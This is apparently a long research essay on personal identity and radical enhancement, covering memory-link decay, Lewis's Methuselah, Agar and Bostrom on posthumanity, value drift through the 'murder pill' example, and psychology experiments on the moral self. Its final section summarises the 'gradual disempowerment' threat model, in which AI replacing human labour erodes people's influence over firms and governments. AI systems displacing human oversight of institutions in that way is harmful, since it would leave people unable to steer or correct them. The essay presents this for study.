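The sister loses links too, although she never accepts an upgrade. If she kept 95 per cent of them each year, by sixty she would have only 13 per cent of the links she had at twenty. Some of the brother's loss therefore comes from living so long, and upgrades could slow it. If a better memory cut his losses to 0.07 per cent a year, he would still have about half his links after a thousand years.

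The calculation assumes that links fail at a constant rate and independently of one another, and neither is likely. A habit that has lasted thirty years will probably last longer than an enthusiasm from last month. Suppose 60 per cent of the brother's links are permanent, and an eighth of the remaining non-permanent links are lost each year. He still loses 5 per cent of his links in the first year, but 66 per cent remain after 14 years and the total never falls below 60 per cent, so he stays strongly connected to his starting point for life.

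If links are not lost independently, the same average can describe a very different life. Suppose that most years bring no change, but each year carries a one in twenty chance of an event that destroys every link at once. The expected share after 14 years is still 49 per cent, but it now reflects a 49 per cent chance that the brother is intact and a 51 per cent chance that the chain has broken. Strokes and religious conversions are milder cases in which many links are lost together, so a low average rate would not be enough to reassure him.

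### Methuselah

Lewis's version of the problem concerns the biblical Methuselah, who lived for 969 years. New memories gradually crowd out his old ones, and his opinions and character change just as completely. To keep the case simple, Lewis supposed that two stages of this life are mentally linked exactly when they lie no more than 137 years apart. On his theory, a person is a series of stages that are all linked to one another, so no person in Methuselah's body lasts longer than 137 years. One lasts from his birth to the age of 137, another from his first birthday to the age of 138, and so on. Counting only those who start at birth or on a birthday, there are 833 of them, and each shares most of their stages with their nearest neighbours.

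Lewis accepted this strange result because he wanted to keep two claims. According to *Lewis* (2001), a teaching handout from New York University, the first is that mental continuity and connectedness are what matters in survival, and the second is that identity is what matters. If both are true, identity has to end when connectedness runs out. Most psychological theorists avoid this by giving connectedness a smaller role. *Is connectedness necessary to what matters in survival?* (2001) says that on the standard version of their theory, a future person can be you, and can have what matters in survival for you, without any direct mental link to you now.

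Early childhood supports the standard version. Hardly anyone remembers being two, but few people conclude that the two-year-old was somebody else. Lewis could reply that some traits last from that age, or that an ordinary life is short enough to fit within a generous limit.

The result depends on where the limit is set. If 95 per cent of the links survived each year and a person ended once half had gone, the sister's first self would end before she was fourteen. If a person ended only when 1 per cent of the links were left, the limit would be about ninety years. The sister could then be one person all her life, while her brother would be a long series of overlapping persons. Lewis's theory doesn't tell us which figure is right, and he regarded the choice as partly a matter of convention.

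### Adding without losing

The calculation so far has counted only lost characteristics. In *The Diachronic Self, chapter 4* (2014), Max More argues that additions need not weaken connectedness at all. He measures it by how many of the earlier person's characteristics the later person still has, not by how many of the later person's characteristics the earlier one had. Someone who learns a second language keeps the first, for example, while someone who gains serenity has to give up his anger. An artificial eye that saw infrared light but was worse than the old one at night could be a mixed case.

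An improvement that removes a thousand links reduces connectedness as much as a decline that does the same. We prefer the improvement, but More warns against treating this preference as evidence that the person has survived to a greater degree. A drastic enough improvement overnight would replace the person with someone else.

On More's measure, the brother could in principle grow without limit and lose nothing. He might keep all 10,000 of his original traits and add a million new ones. The original traits would then make up only about one per cent of his mind. He would still be fond of the village where he grew up, but that fondness might never again affect anything he did. More's measure would still rate him as perfectly connected to his earlier self, which seems too favourable.

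### Agar's warning

The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks that the memories of an ordinary human life would fare badly in a radically enhanced mind. His book *Truly Human Enhancement* accepts moderate enhancement and advises against the radical kind. John Danaher, who writes on the ethics of technology, reconstructed the argument in an article published by the IEET, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. In outline, it runs:

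1. Our memories of our own lives are integral to our identities.
2. To remember an event, we have to reconstruct it from a stored outline, using what we now know, can do and care about.
3. Radical enhancement may change those resources so much that we can no longer reconstruct the memories, or no longer want to.
4. Radical enhancement therefore threatens our identities.

Agar illustrates the second step with Ronald Reagan, who reportedly forgot in his last years that he had been president. Agar guesses that the outlines of those memories survived but that Alzheimer's disease had destroyed the background knowledge Reagan needed to fill them in. An enhanced person would have plenty of knowledge but might lack the interest. Danaher had cycled 120 kilometres on the morning he wrote, and was proud of it. A version of him who could do that without effort would find the ride about as memorable as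 a walk in the park.

Agar also uses the example of Anaplian, a character in Iain M. Banks's novel *Matter*. She comes from a world with sixteenth-century technology and acquires enhancements that let her sense radio waves and switch off pain. She then cares less and less about who she used to be. This is weak evidence, partly because Anaplian is fictional. Danaher also points out that her people were backward and patriarchal, which would be a good reason to lose interest in them even without enhancement.

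The argument's third step combines losing the ability to remember with losing the wish to. Danaher expects that recordings would keep the past available to anyone who wanted it. The brother could then look up his sister's wedding but never bother to. A memory theorist could say that this link survives, just as the sister can still recall her old school timetable although she never thinks about it. The memory has lost its importance to him. Agar intends his argument both as a warning that the brother's future may not contain what he now values and as a reason to think he will cease to exist, but it is stronger as a warning.

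He claims only that radical enhancement could have this effect, and that risking it is imprudent. Danaher compares the choice with a young person's decision about whether to smoke. She wants to be healthy at fifty, but if she becomes addicted, her later self will want a cigarette more than good health. She should treat that later self as an opponent and deny her the chance to act. The brother can't count on his enhanced self to look after his present interests either, particularly since people tend to care more about their future than their past.

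Danaher (2014), in *Radical Enhancement and Perpetual Childhood*, asks why someone could not become posthuman in partial stages, each strongly linked to the one before. Agar (2014), in *Letter from Agar to Danaher on latest IEET articles*, answers that people have reason to resist some gradual changes too. For example, slow dementia is less frightening than sudden dementia, but it is still unwelcome.

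That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks gradualness makes a change acceptable. It doesn't show that enhancement resembles dementia, which takes abilities away without giving any in return. For that, Agar relies on the claim that many of the things we value most, such as how we relate to the people closest to us or what we learn about human beings from Jane Austen's novels, presuppose roughly human capacities. He doesn't consider being posthuman inferior, or being a chimpanzee, but he thinks it would be a mistake for him to become either, given what he values.

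Danaher also objected that radical enhancement might be the only way to avoid death. Agar agreed that this could justify the risk, just as it can be right to jump from a moving car that is heading for a cliff. He would still rather survive with moderate enhancements, and he added that his argument gives no grounds for rejecting radical life extension. But a moderately enhanced person who lived for a thousand years would still lose memory links to their earlier self every year, so the problem of accumulated forgetting also applies to the future Agar prefers.

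### The comparison with growing up

Everyone who reaches adulthood has changed radically once. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord used this fact to test whether people oppose enhancement merely because they favour whatever already exists. Adults have abandoned most of what they cared about at six and, with some exceptions, are glad of it. If that change was good for us, we need a reason to think a second would be bad.

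Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, used the comparison with growing up to pose a dilemma for the critics. On a generous standard of identity, an infant survives growing up, and an adult could survive becoming posthuman if the change were no more profound. On a strict standard, neither survives, but nobody considers growing up a misfortune. Bostrom counted as posthuman anyone whose health, cognition or emotional capacity greatly exceeded what any current human could reach without new technology, so a man who was fit at 170 but otherwise ordinary would qualify.

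The first changes Bostrom describes are modest. A bad knee heals and difficult books start to make sense. You give up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone, and instead of talking about football in the pub with your old friends, you find new ones with weightier interests. By your 170th birthday, you speak a language that can express thoughts no unaugmented human could have. Bostrom says your life improves by any reasonable criteria during the first steps. But by the end of those steps, all within the ordinary human range, you have already given up your weekends with your old friends. Someone who loved those weekends could reasonably ask whether Bostrom's criteria match their own.

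Agar replies that becoming an adult has a special role in a life. On his definition, quoted by Danaher, adults have the mental resources to make final decisions about their own lives, and children do not. We stop an eight-year-old from marrying or joining the army, however well she argues for it, because the woman she becomes will be a better judge. If an adult expects radical enhancement, his decisions about marriage and his life's work become provisional in the same way, because he will later judge them as someone he can't yet understand. Unlike a child, he has no parents who have been through the change and can stop him from committing himself too early. If he keeps wanting further enhancements, his judgement never becomes final.

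Danaher objects that Agar comes close to defining adulthood as the stage after which nobody should want to change. He also doubts that any period of a life has authority over the others. He worries least about the missing parents, because the first people to become posthuman could guide the next. Perpetual childhood seems less alarming if we think of a scientist who expects to understand far more in ten years but is still entitled to choose this year's experiments. Yearly upgrades would make the brother's plans provisional, as most sensible plans already are.

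Agar gives a better reply in his letter. Most children want to grow up, which is why their future judgement counts now. An adult who does not expect or want radical enhancement has no obligation to imagine what an enhanced judge would think of her marriage. This argument fully defends the sister's choice, but it does much less to show that her brother, who wants to change, is making a mistake.

Bostrom allowed for people like her. His example is Mr Bloggs, who is devoted to his wife, and one of her deepest wishes is that he not become posthuman. The change might be bad for him overall even if it made him healthier and wiser. Bostrom considered this a special case, because most people could still keep their promises and finish their projects afterwards. He also listed conditions under which a transformation should raise no serious problem of identity. Among other things, the changes should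 add capacities without removing old ones, happen gradually and by free choice at each step, and let the person keep old memories and many of their basic desires and relationships. The brother might meet all these demanding conditions over fifty years, but over a thousand he would have to keep meeting them long after most of his friends had changed or died.

In his later book, *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom considers what would give life meaning once machines could do all necessary work and people could reshape their own minds. The ability to reshape one's own mind complicates the comparison with growing up. We trust adults who say they are glad to have grown up partly because nobody adjusted them to be glad. If the brother can remove his own boredom or regret, his contentment at nine hundred is poor evidence that he chose well as a young man.

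### Whether it helps to go slowly

The wish to preserve identity through gradual change has an ancient background in Aristotle, who asked whether we should want our friends to become gods, the greatest good there is. He thought not, because a friend who became a god would no longer be the man he was, and we wish him good things as a human being. Walker (2008), in *Cognitive Enhancement and the Identity Objection*, applied this to rights. My right to enhance myself covers only changes that I would survive, so if the posthuman would be somebody else, I can't claim a right to become one.

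Walker suspected that we find Aristotle persuasive because we picture the friend changing in an instant. If he grew wiser over decades, too slowly for anyone to notice from day to day, we might be less inclined to say he had gone. On this view, which Walker called gradualism, people would have a right to a series of small interventions but not to an overnight transformation. He then questioned whether even this restriction was necessary. He imagined an island people whose babies turn into educated adults overnight when they are two days old. The islanders would regard the baby and the adult as one individual, and it is hard to prove them wrong. Perhaps we insist on gradual change only because we are used to it. The example is a weaker objection to gradualism for adults, though, since a two-day-old has hardly any psychological links to lose.

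An Oxford ethics blog post, *Effort, psychological continuity, human enhancement and superintelligence*, gives a more definite reason for going slowly. It compares a racist who gradually comes to care about everyone, through reflection and experience, with one who changes in the same way by taking a combination of drugs. Even if they become exactly alike, more intentions, deliberations and desires connect the first man to his earlier self, which makes his change more like living a long life and the second man's more like dying suddenly. The extra effort has no value of its own, so taking the harder route would be foolish if an easier one produced the same learning and the same connections.

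This is plausible, but slow change preserves continuity better than it preserves connectedness. Suppose two men each keep 20 per cent of their original psychological links, one after a single night of change and the other after thirty years. Only the first has broken the chain of continuity, but both have lost the same 80 per cent of their links. The second man gains something more only if his plan to improve was itself a link that lasted, or if the years of deliberation helped him decide what to keep. The first man could also have planned carefully before his single night. One clear advantage of slow change is that a man who dislikes what is happening to him after five years can stop.

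The philosopher Raymond Martin thinks many people would choose the single night. In a case that More discusses, a safe and painless operation turns you into the person you most want to be, but the more it improves you, the more of your past you forget. Martin concludes that many of us want to be fulfilled more than we want to exist. More agrees that many people would have the operation but denies that they would cease to exist. He argues that your ideal self shares your values, since you would not otherwise consider it ideal, and that for most people values matter more to identity than memories do. Many participants in experiments also treat moral traits as central to who someone is. More's answer works for a change that someone specifies in advance and undergoes once, but the brother's thousandth upgrade will follow ideals that the previous 999 may have changed.

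One way to avoid the problem is to spread the change over many generations. Brennan (2023), in *Weak transhumanism*, accepts Agar's warning for adults but argues that humanity could reach radical enhancement through moderate ones. Each generation would adopt one more moderate enhancement. Children would receive all the earlier ones before birth or in infancy, when they have only a rudimentary identity to lose, and Brennan would measure each person's baseline from about age two. No adult would change radically. If every generation raised some capacity by 20 per cent, forty generations would raise it almost 1,500-fold in about a thousand years.

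Brennan admits that this will disappoint transhumanists, since they would be dead long before it succeeded. The brother gets only his own moderate share from it. If later people could no longer relate to their ancestors, humanity as a whole would lose something, although no individual would. Brennan says society should not take the next step if the only one available is radical.

Brennan makes an exception for people who had refused earlier enhancements and wanted to catch up. A resident who left the reserve in its tenth century would be in this position, making in one jump the changes that the outside world had made in forty steps. Brennan would allow this case by case, with medical and psychological assessment like that for voluntary euthanasia, and he calls the risk "identity-death". The longer a reserve lasted, the more leaving it would resemble the sudden transformation that gradualists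 warn against.

### The murder pill

Slow change also gives time for value drift, a change in what someone cares about that builds up over many steps without anyone choosing it as a whole. *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, by Scott Alexander, illustrates this with an imaginary Gandhi who refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would make him a murderer. He is then offered the same sum to take a pill that would reduce his reluctance to murder by only 1 per cent. He accepts, because he could give the money to charity and still be one of the gentlest people alive.

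Suppose the original Gandhi would accept going down to 95 per cent of his former reluctance, but no further. He reaches that point after five pills. But the man at 95 per cent now decides whether to take the sixth pill, and he cares a little less about pacifism, so he would accept going down to 90. At 90, he would accept 85. After twenty such rounds, he has taken a hundred pills and become a murderer with a hundred million dollars. The original Gandhi would have been horrified by this outcome, even though Gandhi approved of the next few pills at every stage.

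Alexander's remedy is a fixed limit, which he calls a Schelling fence. A Schelling point is an option that people settle on because it stands out, even if it is otherwise arbitrary. Gandhi could swear to stop at five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. Alexander uses midnight as his limit when he plays a computer game in the evening. Ten more minutes seem harmless at midnight, and just as harmless at ten past. He can stop only if he sees that playing past midnight means giving up the one limit he was likely to respect.

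At 95 per cent, Gandhi will wish he had set the limit at 90, so the limit has to hold even when he sincerely wants to move it. The brother could use the reserve's law to hold himself to a limit. Under Moravec's rules, he would lose his home, his vote and his pension if he exceeded the human limit, much as Gandhi would lose his possessions if he took the sixth pill. The limit is intended to protect the people who stay, but it would also help a hesitant person stop in time.

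The example is persuasive because we already know that murder is wrong and because each pill's effect is given as a percentage. An upgrade that improved the brother's memory might weaken his loyalty to his family without his noticing. It might also correct a prejudice. The reformed racist in the Oxford example has moved far from his original values, and a limit set at twenty on how far they could change would have kept him a racist. The brother can't reliably tell beforehand whether a change would be corruption or learning, because he would need better values than his own to judge.

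### Choosing an unknown self

Even if the brother trusted his later values, he would not know what it was like to live by them. The philosopher L. A. Paul examines this difficulty in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Her best-known example is a chance to become a vampire. Your friends who have done it say they love it and that no human can understand what it is like. You can't work out whether you would enjoy being a vampire, because you could find out only by becoming one, and that would also change what you enjoy.

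Ordinary decisions, such as whether to have a child, can have the same structure. The usual advice is to imagine each outcome, estimate how good it would be and choose the best. Paul argues that this fails when you can't imagine one of the outcomes and when choosing it would change the preferences by which you judge. Asking the vampires is of limited use because they judge by vampire standards. The same doubt applies to Danaher's suggestion that early posthumans could guide the others. They could warn newcomers of dangers, but their view that the change had been worthwhile would not be neutral.

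Paul suggests that people can instead decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like. Curiosity would then be a good reason for the brother to accept an upgrade, and a lack of it would be a good reason for his sister to refuse. The suggestion is less satisfying for someone with a family, because curiosity seems a weak reason to risk his attachment to them.

Small steps appear to solve the problem, since the brother can imagine remembering names slightly better. Brennan says that people would have "a decent idea of what lies ahead" at each moderate stage. But although the brother, or rather a long line of his successors, makes a thousand well-informed decisions, nobody makes an informed decision about the whole change. If the brother wants to choose his life as a whole, he still has to choose something he can't imagine.

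### Ways to limit the drift

The simplest precaution is a pause. Brennan proposes leaving a generation between enhancements, with scientific supervision and the option to withdraw at any time, so that society could discover harmful effects before they accumulated. The brother might similarly wait ten years after each upgrade and ask his family whether he had become colder. A pause would reveal sudden damage and side effects that take time to appear. It would not prevent ordinary forgetting, which continues during it. It would not prevent approved drift either, because the man who decides at the end of the pause has already been changed by the last upgrade, just as Gandhi could wait a year between pills and still become a murderer.

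An upgrade that he could reverse would give him more protection, but only for as long as he wanted to reverse it. He would have a chip removed if it made him miserable, but probably not if it made him happy and indifferent to his sister. Reversal would not restore what he had forgotten unless someone had stored a record of his earlier mind. Restoring a record three hundred years old would erase three centuries of memories and friendships, and the man who had lived them could reasonably see this as his own death. Reversal therefore works best soon after a change, when the brother has little to lose by going back but has had little time to notice what is wrong.

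Earlier selves might have a veto over later changes. The judge would have to be the original brother, because each Gandhi approves of the next and asking only the previous year's self would be useless. He could leave written instructions for an institution to enforce, or perhaps a copy of himself to decide. This would stop him from becoming something he had clearly ruled out, such as a person who would harm his sister. But he could not anticipate most of the choices his later selves would face, and he would forbid some improvements only because he did not understand them. A twenty-five-year-old has no obvious claim to govern a man of six hundred if Agar is right that better-informed judgement should prevail. If Danaher is right that no stage of life has automatic authority over another, neither can simply overrule the other.

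In the last part of *The Age of Robots*, Moravec suggests that the beings in space would try to preserve their fundamentals, perhaps by dividing their minds into a detailed design that changes often and a "rarely-altered constitution" of general principles that they deliberately leave unquestioned. The brother could redesign his memory and senses every year but keep his honesty and his concern for his sister in the constitution. This would preserve most of what makes him himself on More's view, but rather little on a memory theory.

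A constitution would prevent an upgrade from changing his values casually or by accident of design, but the meaning of its principles could still shift. A rule to "protect people" might keep the same wording while his idea of what counts as a person grew narrower. Moravec also expected occasional amendments, by accident or after long study. If one amendment a century replaced 5 per cent of what remained of the original, about 60 per cent of the original would remain after a thousand years. This is the same decay that began with the brother's memories, but a hundred times slower.

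Moravec thought the constitutions would also evolve "by Darwinian processes", with those that made their owners more successful spreading and ineffective ones dying out. The brother might keep his principles perfectly and still be outnumbered by beings whose principles helped them take more space and energy. If he borrowed parts of successful neighbours' constitutions to survive, each decision would be reasonable, but concern for his sister on Earth might be one of the first clauses he dropped.

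## What do people judge and choose in experiments and surveys?

If the brother dropped his concern for his sister, she might say he was no longer the man she grew up with, even if he could still describe every holiday they took together. Psychologists have tested whether people generally judge this way. Their experiments show which changes people fear and which might convince his family that he had gone. They can't establish whether he has survived, because a majority can be wrong about that.

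### Conscience and memory

*The essential moral self* (Strohminger and Nichols, 2014) reports five online experiments with American participants. In one, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant in 2049 who injures his head in a car crash. Surgeons replace the damaged parts of his brain with tissue from a frozen stock. Each participant read one of five descriptions of Jim after the operation and rated the claim that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree).

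The average was 2.3 when Jim thought and acted as before, 2.7 when he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 when he had lost either all his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 when he had lost his conscience, so that he couldn't tell right from wrong or be moved by anyone's suffering. The midpoint of the scale is 4, so only the loss of conscience led participants, on average, to doubt that he was still Jim. They did not, on average, doubt it when he had lost all his memories, although the direct memory view implies that this would have ended his existence.

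The version in which Jim's mind is unchanged is relevant to the case of Dave, whose engineers replace his brain one per cent at a time. New tissue alone troubled hardly any participants, and nobody in this group explained their rating by saying that brain tissue makes a person who he is. But Jim received living tissue, and only where his own was damaged. People might react differently to silicon, or to a patient with none of his original brain left.

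In another experiment, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently removed one trait, and rated how much the person would change, from 0 per cent (the same person) to 100 per cent (completely different). The ratings averaged 61 per cent for removing moral traits and 39 per cent for removing memories, but they varied widely between memories. Participants rated losing cherished memories of time with one's parents at 53 per cent, and losing memories of commuting at 22 per cent. They rated someone who could no longer recognise loved ones as 69 per cent changed, and someone who could no longer recognise celebrities as 19 per cent changed, though both have the same kind of deficit.

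Strohminger and Nichols conclude that memories matter to people mainly because of their connection with relationships. This fits poorly with Parfit's test of strong connectedness, which only counts links. If every link counts equally, forgetting ten train journeys is a greater loss than forgetting one parent. The participants evidently gave the most weight to links that affect how a person treats others.

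The same ranking appeared when the stories involved souls. Strohminger and Nichols asked 318 people which of Jim's traits would follow his soul into a new body, and moral traits came first whether or not the participants believed in souls. Another 118 people chose which trait in a pair was more likely to survive reincarnation. They picked honesty in 89 per cent of its pairings and intelligence in 38 per cent. Souls and reincarnation may make people think of religion, and so of morality, which is one reason the researchers also tested an ordinary case.

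In one study, 79 people imagined meeting a friend they had last seen forty years before and rated how far each of 56 possible changes would alter the friend's true self. Becoming racist scored 74 per cent and becoming cruel 71, while becoming better at multitasking scored 32 and gaining sharper night vision 19. By this measure, the brother's early upgrades to his memory and senses would hardly alter his true self, and his family would begin to doubt that he was the same man when he started treating people differently.

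*The essential moral self*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replication studies, lists one replication of this finding, by Feldman and Wong (2025), and records it as successful.

### Changes for better and worse

Phineas Gage, an American railway worker, survived an iron rod through his frontal lobe in 1848. He had been responsible and mild, but afterwards he was so foul-tempered that people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Philosophers often cite him as evidence that a large enough change seems to end a person. Tobia (2015), in *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, suspected that people were responding more to whether the change was for better or worse than to its size.

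Tobia gave each of 140 participants one of two stories about a man named Phineas who has an accident. Phineas changes from very kind to cruel in one story and from cruel to kind in the other. In both, a character named Art thinks Phineas has changed but is the same person, while another named Bart thinks the original Phineas no longer exists. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (strongly agree with Art) to 7 (strongly agree with Bart). The average was 3.26 when Phineas became cruel and 2.61 when he became kind. The direction of the change made a modest difference, but both averages were on Art's side. If pressed, most people who say "he's no longer Gage" would probably not say that Gage has died.

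Tobia also tested one of Parfit's stories. A young Russian with socialist ideals will one day inherit vast estates. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks, because he thinks a man without those ideals would no longer be him. In middle age, he asks her to revoke it. A second group of 140 people read either this story or one in which the young man wants to keep the land and the older man wants to give it away. Participants were more inclined to see the older man as a different person when he had become less generous, with averages of 3.63 for the original story and 2.85 for the reversed one.

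Tobia's question about the Russian also mentioned the promise. Art said the husband could release his wife from it, and Bart said he could not. Someone who thought she should keep her word might have leaned towards Bart's answer for that reason. The story is still relevant to the brother, who might leave written instructions to restrain his later selves. The people who enforced them might be stricter about changes they disliked than about equally large ones they admired.

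If it is irrelevant to identity whether a person changes for better or worse, Tobia argues, then intuitions about Gage are poor evidence for a theory of identity, because they partly reflect an irrelevant factor. They may be exaggerations, like "I'm not myself today". If it is relevant, whether somebody still exists depends partly on whether he has improved. The first option is easier to accept, since a cruel Phineas would presumably still be his parents' son and still owe his taxes.

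The novel *Flowers for Algernon* makes the second option look even stranger. Its hero, Charlie, has a mental disability until an operation makes him brilliant, but he gradually loses his new intelligence. Tobia notes that readers see the brilliant man as the real Charlie and his decline as something like a death. If the early Charlie is the same person as the brilliant one, and the brilliant one is not the same person as the final one, then the early and final Charlies are different people, although they are very much alike. The same could happen if the brother reversed his upgrades. His sister might think she had her brother back, while friends who had known him only since the upgrades might feel they had lost him.

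People think moral improvement can change who someone is, too. In the pill experiment, removing psychopathy was judged to change a person more than removing any other moral trait, at 74 per cent, and few people would call that a decline. *Investigating the Moral Self*, a research team's summary of its work, likewise reports that people judge moral change in either direction to disrupt identity more than memory loss does. The team also found that people with more psychopathic traits gave morality less extra weight, or none, so a brother who became cold enough might not understand why his family thought he was no longer the same person.

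### One's own future

Molouki and Bartels (2017), in *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, asked 292 people to imagine 40 of their own characteristics changing. One group imagined improvements, another imagined declines, and a third imagined changes with no direction specified. Participants rated each change from 0 ("really be myself") to 100 ("not at all be myself"). On average, they thought they would remain more themselves after improvements (27) than after unspecified changes (44) or declines (50).

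The table shows the results for unspecified changes alongside those from two of the experiments on other people. All three used a scale from 0 to 100, but their questions and lists of traits differed, so the order within each column is more informative than the exact figures.

| What changes | Someone else, after a pill | A friend, after forty years | Oneself, in the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 61 | 62 | 63 |
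| Personality | 52 | 45 | 48 |
| Desires and preferences | 40 | 31 | 37 |
| Memories | 39 | 36 | 26 |

Memories rank last when people think about themselves, which is surprising because one might expect amnesia to be most frightening to the person who has it. The question may explain part of this, because it asked about characteristics changing, and a memory that fades or becomes clearer is a much smaller change than losing one's whole past, as Jim did.

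Expectations also made a large difference. Another 299 people chose traits that they expected to improve, stay the same or get worse. The average disruption was 72 when a trait they had expected to stay the same got worse, but 39 when they had expected the decline. People also felt less themselves if an expected improvement didn't happen (34) than if it did (19).

People's wishes had a similar effect in a study of another 310 people. For the trait they most wanted to improve, staying the same scored 33 and improving scored 15. For the trait they most wanted to keep as it was, staying the same scored 14 and improving scored 18. Someone who sees themselves as always growing might therefore feel less like themselves if their upgrades stopped. Someone who improved without wanting to might feel almost as much like themselves as if they had stayed the same. However, the participants were thinking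 of ordinary self-improvement, not brain implants.

These ratings seem to measure something close to being true to oneself. They don't measure survival in the philosophers' sense, because in the experiment on expectations, imagining that a trait stayed the same produced an average disruption rating of 29, and nobody ceases to exist by staying the same. Wilson, in *Enhancement and Identity*, argues that people who haven't studied the metaphysics tend to confuse survival with self-concept, partly because memories of one's own life support both. Tobia's question about Art and Bart separates the two better, and participants mostly answered that the person was still alive.

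### The missing variable

The proposals depend on the idea that slow change is safer, but none of these experiments presented the same change at two different speeds. The forty-year friendship experiment comes closest to testing this idea. Its scores for morality and memory are close to those in the pill experiment, where the change happens as soon as someone swallows the pill. This doesn't show that speed makes no difference, because the two experiments used different people and different questions. The participants in the friendship experiment also learned only what their friend was like at the end. Unlike the sister, they didn't watch the change happen.

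Molouki and Bartels did not specify a time period in their first experiment, then asked 67 other people to imagine changes within one year and found a similar pattern. The two methods differ too little to test gradualism. A proper test would describe the same large moral change to everyone, tell some people that it happened overnight and others that it took forty years, and ask whether the original person still exists. A third group could read that the person had approved every step. If slow change seemed safer only to this group, people would be responding to consent rather than speed.

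### Which traits people would alter

People seem to protect the traits they think make them who they are. *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals* (Riis, Simmons and Goodwin, 2008) reports four studies of whether young, healthy people would take drugs to enhance their minds. Participants were much more reluctant to enhance traits they considered fundamental to themselves, such as ease in company, than less fundamental ones, such as the ability to concentrate. According to Strohminger and Nichols, people were least willing to enhance empathy and kindness.

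The proposals set their limits on other grounds. Moravec's limit depends on how far an ability exceeds the human range, and Yudkowsky's depends on the date of the technology. Under Moravec's law, people on Earth could take a drug that made them somewhat kinder, which many would refuse, but could not acquire superhuman concentration, which some of the same people might like. Many people would probably want some upgrades and not others, so neither the sister's way of life nor her brother's would suit them.

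The reluctance was also easy to reduce. When advertising slogans described a drug as enabling a person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, people became more interested in changing a fundamental trait and no longer preferred to change less fundamental ones. A clinic selling the brother's upgrades would presumably describe them as enabling, too.

Moral opinions had a less obvious effect. Riis and colleagues found that people who considered an enhancement morally acceptable were more likely to want it legal, but no more willing to take it. But Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2019), in *Moral attitudes and willingness to enhance and repair cognition with brain stimulation*, found that moral acceptability was related to willingness to use the technology. The results might differ because Riis and colleagues asked about drugs rather than brain stimulation, or because Medaglia and colleagues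 also asked about using the technology on other people.

In the brain-stimulation surveys described in Drexel University's *Would You Zap Your Brain to Improve Your Memory?*, volunteers said how willing they would be to enhance each of 16 mental functions in a healthy person and to repair it after a brain injury. Some functions, such as empathy and self-confidence, were central to a person's identity, while others, such as memory and reflexes, were peripheral. Volunteers were most willing to repair the central functions in other people. People may therefore resist enhancing their own character but still want doctors to restore someone else's.

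*Bottom Up Ethics*, a study of public attitudes to enhancement at school and at work, cites earlier research on twelve mental and social abilities, in which people were also more comfortable with bringing someone up to the norm than with raising someone above it. A reserve that allowed treatment and forbade enhancement would fit this common attitude, even if philosophers can't define the boundary precisely. But the paper also cites experiments in which respondents thought it quite likely that they would use enhancers at work, so what people approve of may not match what they would use when a job is at stake.

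*Personality and willingness towards performance enhancement and body modification* summarises an online survey in Austria in which attitudes to drugs and genetic modification were more negative than attitudes to electrical brain stimulation or uploading. This is unexpected, because uploading is the one that could leave nothing of the original brain. Perhaps respondents thought they might really be offered the drugs but saw uploading as science fiction. People who were more open to new experiences were less negative about uploading. If that held for real decisions, those who stayed behind would tend to be less adventurous from the start than those who left.

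Stated willingness is a poor guide to how many people would actually leave. Slogans raised it in the drug studies. In *Moral Framing and Mechanisms Influence Public Willingness to Optimize Cognition*, a study of 1,328 people by Haslam, Yaden and Medaglia, moral reflection lowered it, especially for brain stimulation. If a few words can change people's answers in either direction, forecasts of who would accept a thousand years of upgrades deserve little trust.

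People also misjudge how much they will change even when no technology is involved. *A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* compared people's predictions about their personality, values and performance with what later happened. On average, they underestimated how much they would change, and they especially overlooked changes for the worse. So the brother would probably sign his first consent form expecting smaller and happier changes than he will experience. His sister could make the same mistake by assuming that she will always want to stay.

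### A poll on preferred futures

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of advanced technology, polled the public on Tegmark's twelve scenarios. Tegmark (2017) presents the first 14,866 responses in *Superintelligence survey*. The poll asked people whether they wanted superintelligence, who should control it, whether life should spread into space and which scenario they preferred.

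The respondents chose to take part, and the institute promoted the survey alongside Tegmark's book, so the large number of answers doesn't make the sample representative. If one person in ten wanted to live among superintelligent machines, and those people were nine times as likely as everyone else to fill in the survey, they would make up half of the respondents, even after a million more answers collected in the same way.

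Respondents to a poll of this kind say what sort of society they would like, but not which part of it they would live in. The founders of a reserve most need to know the latter, and even proper sampling would not reveal it. The sister and her brother could both choose the scenario in which humans, cyborgs and uploads live side by side in peace, even though she wants to stay as she is and he wants to change.

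## Could people stay unaugmented for generations?

The founders of a reserve could find out who wanted to live there by opening it and counting who moved in, but predicting who would still be there five hundred years later is much harder. Even if nobody ever attacked the reserve and its guardian kept every promise, it could empty, either because life without upgrades became so hard that people reluctantly left, or because too few of the children born there chose to stay.

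### Work that nobody needs

Suppose the sister keeps accounts for a living, outside any reserve. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone, so her first rivals would be such teams. They could win because they are efficient, even if their work reflects human values less well. Her brother, with his assistant inside his head, would be faster still, and she could match him only by accepting the same implant.

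In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe where this competition could lead. They first ask why institutions serve people at all. People steer institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, but Kulveit and colleagues think institutions' dependence on people is a less visible and more important influence. Businesses need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a harmful ideology needs living followers. In the United States, pay for labour makes up about 60 per cent of the economy, and consumer spending about 70 per cent.

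If machines could do nearly all the work, people's influence would fade, even if nobody planned it. Firms that insisted on human staff would lose to firms that didn't. Families and employers would spend less on training people for jobs that machines were about to take, which would make people even less useful. Governments would draw their revenue from AI companies, so they would have less reason to educate citizens or listen to them. Automated police would break up protests without the hesitation that human officers sometimes show. Companies could use their growing wealth to shape laws and opinion, so people who had lost influence over the economy would also lose influence over the state.

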